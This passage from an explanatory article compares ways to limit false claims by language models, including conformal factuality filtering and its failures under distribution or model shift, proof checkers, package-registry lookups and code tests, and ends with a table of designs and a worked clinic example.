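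Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 hand-labelled questions from each of three sets. They scored each claim by how often it reappeared in five other answers to the same question. For biographies, removing roughly half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from 25–30% to about 80%. On Natural Questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing about a tenth produced a similar gain.

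### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is strict in that it applies to whole answers, so a biography with one false claim among 30 counts as a failure. It is weaker than it sounds in other respects.

The statistical guarantee holds only on average across questions. Suppose that 80% of users ask about famous people and get answers without falsehoods 98% of the time, while the rest ask about obscure people and get such answers only 58% of the time. The system then meets a 90% target overall but is unreliable for anyone asking about obscure people.

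The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of labelled questions. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, and the measured rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A larger set would reduce this variation.

Under conformal filtering, an empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims. If the filter empties 60% of answers and 10% of all answers contain a falsehood, a quarter of the non-empty answers contain one. The method therefore bounds errors as a share of all questions. Bounding them as a share of non-empty answers also requires measuring what share of answers are non-empty.

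In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined conformal filtering with retrieval, always giving the model reference text sufficient to answer the question. At high factuality targets, the filter still often left nothing useful in the answer. Larger models were not consistently better at scoring claims, and small programs that check whether a text implies a claim did as well or better with less than a hundredth of the computation.

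### When the questions or the system change

Exchangeability fails if new questions differ from the labelled ones. A threshold set on well-documented people may be too low for obscure people, because a model's false claims about them could score higher. Chen and colleagues tested a related change by setting the threshold on claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Factuality sometimes fell below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems.

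They also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. As the share of replacements rose, factuality dropped sharply below the target. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the labelled data restored factuality but left many more answers empty. To use this fix, a developer would have to know in advance how many such errors to expect.

The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested the method on multiple-choice questions, where it returns a set of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. They varied the temperature, which controls how concentrated the model's probabilities are, and the numerical precision of its stored weights. On one test with eight small models, the sets included the right option 90.2% of the time on average when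 the settings matched those used to choose the threshold, but only 63.9% when they differed. The size of the effect varied, and some mismatches made the sets too cautious instead.

One remedy is to calculate a threshold for every setting and use the strictest. This preserves the guarantee for all the settings tested, but makes the sets of options larger and therefore less informative. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses changes in subject matter. But no method can cover every possible change, because labelled examples provide no information about questions that have nothing in common with them.

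### Rejecting false outputs exactly

In some fields, a program can check an output without any labelled examples. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the checker is sound, it will not accept a false theorem, however often the model invents a faulty proof. The model can keep generating proofs until one passes, or the system can report that it found none.

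Simpler checks can catch invented names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages that five recent models mentioned did not exist, about the same rate as the best models of 2024. A program can look up each name in the official registry and reject any that are missing, and it can test web addresses in a similar way. But a real package may be wrong for the task, and an attacker can register a name that models often invent. A working link may also lead to a page that does not support the claim.

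Tests of computer code fall between these cases, because they try only some inputs. Let p be the chance that a model's program is correct, and β the chance that an incorrect program passes the tests. If correct programs always pass, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

(1 − p)β / (p + (1 − p)β)

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Wrong among accepted, β = 0 | Wrong among accepted, β = 1% |
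|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 0% | 8% |
| 1% | 0% | 50% |

An exact checker (β = 0) protects users however weak the model is. A checker that misses 1% of errors gives little protection on tasks the model can rarely do, because false successes become as common as real ones. Retrying until a program passes produces more accepted programs but, if the attempts are independent, does not lower the share of them that are wrong.

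Even an exact checker can only compare an output with a specification, so someone still has to judge whether the specification matches what the user meant. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes tests for 2023 and 2024 but fails for 2100. A formal theorem may also differ subtly from the statement a mathematician had in mind, and the checker does not verify the model's explanation of the proof in ordinary language.

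Most questions people ask a chatbot have no exact checker. A birth register can serve as one for a birthday, but only if it lists the right person and the entry is correct.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it bounds | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval or live search | nothing, but it lowers the average | the search finds the right source and the model uses it | searches, longer prompts |
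| Abstention trained on retrieved text | nothing, but it lowers the average | new questions resemble the training questions | some right answers lost |
| External fact store | nothing, but it raises the share of right answers | the store holds the fact and the lookup finds it | annotated training text, a large index |
| Mismatch detector or gate | nothing, but it lowers the average | the evidence is correct and errors look different from sound answers | right answers withheld, up to 22 model calls |
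| Conformal filtering | the average chance that an answer contains a false claim | new questions and settings match the labelled ones | labelling, true claims deleted, empty answers |
| Registry lookup | invented names in accepted outputs | the registry is complete | little, but the content goes unchecked |
| Code tests | failures on the tested inputs | the tests express what the user wants | writing and running tests |
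| Proof checker | false theorems among accepted proofs | the checker is sound and the formal statement is the intended one | formal statements, problems left unanswered |

A developer can combine these designs. The clinic in the earlier example, which wants at most 1% of its answers to be false at 80% coverage, could use retrieval to supply the facts and a conformal filter, set using its own questions, to provide the bound. To meet that target, the filter must allow falsehoods in at most 0.8% of all answers (1% of 80%), which requires at least 124 labelled questions. The clinic would also have to confirm that the filter leaves a useful answer to 80% of questions, and reset the threshold whenever it changes the model, its settings or the documents.
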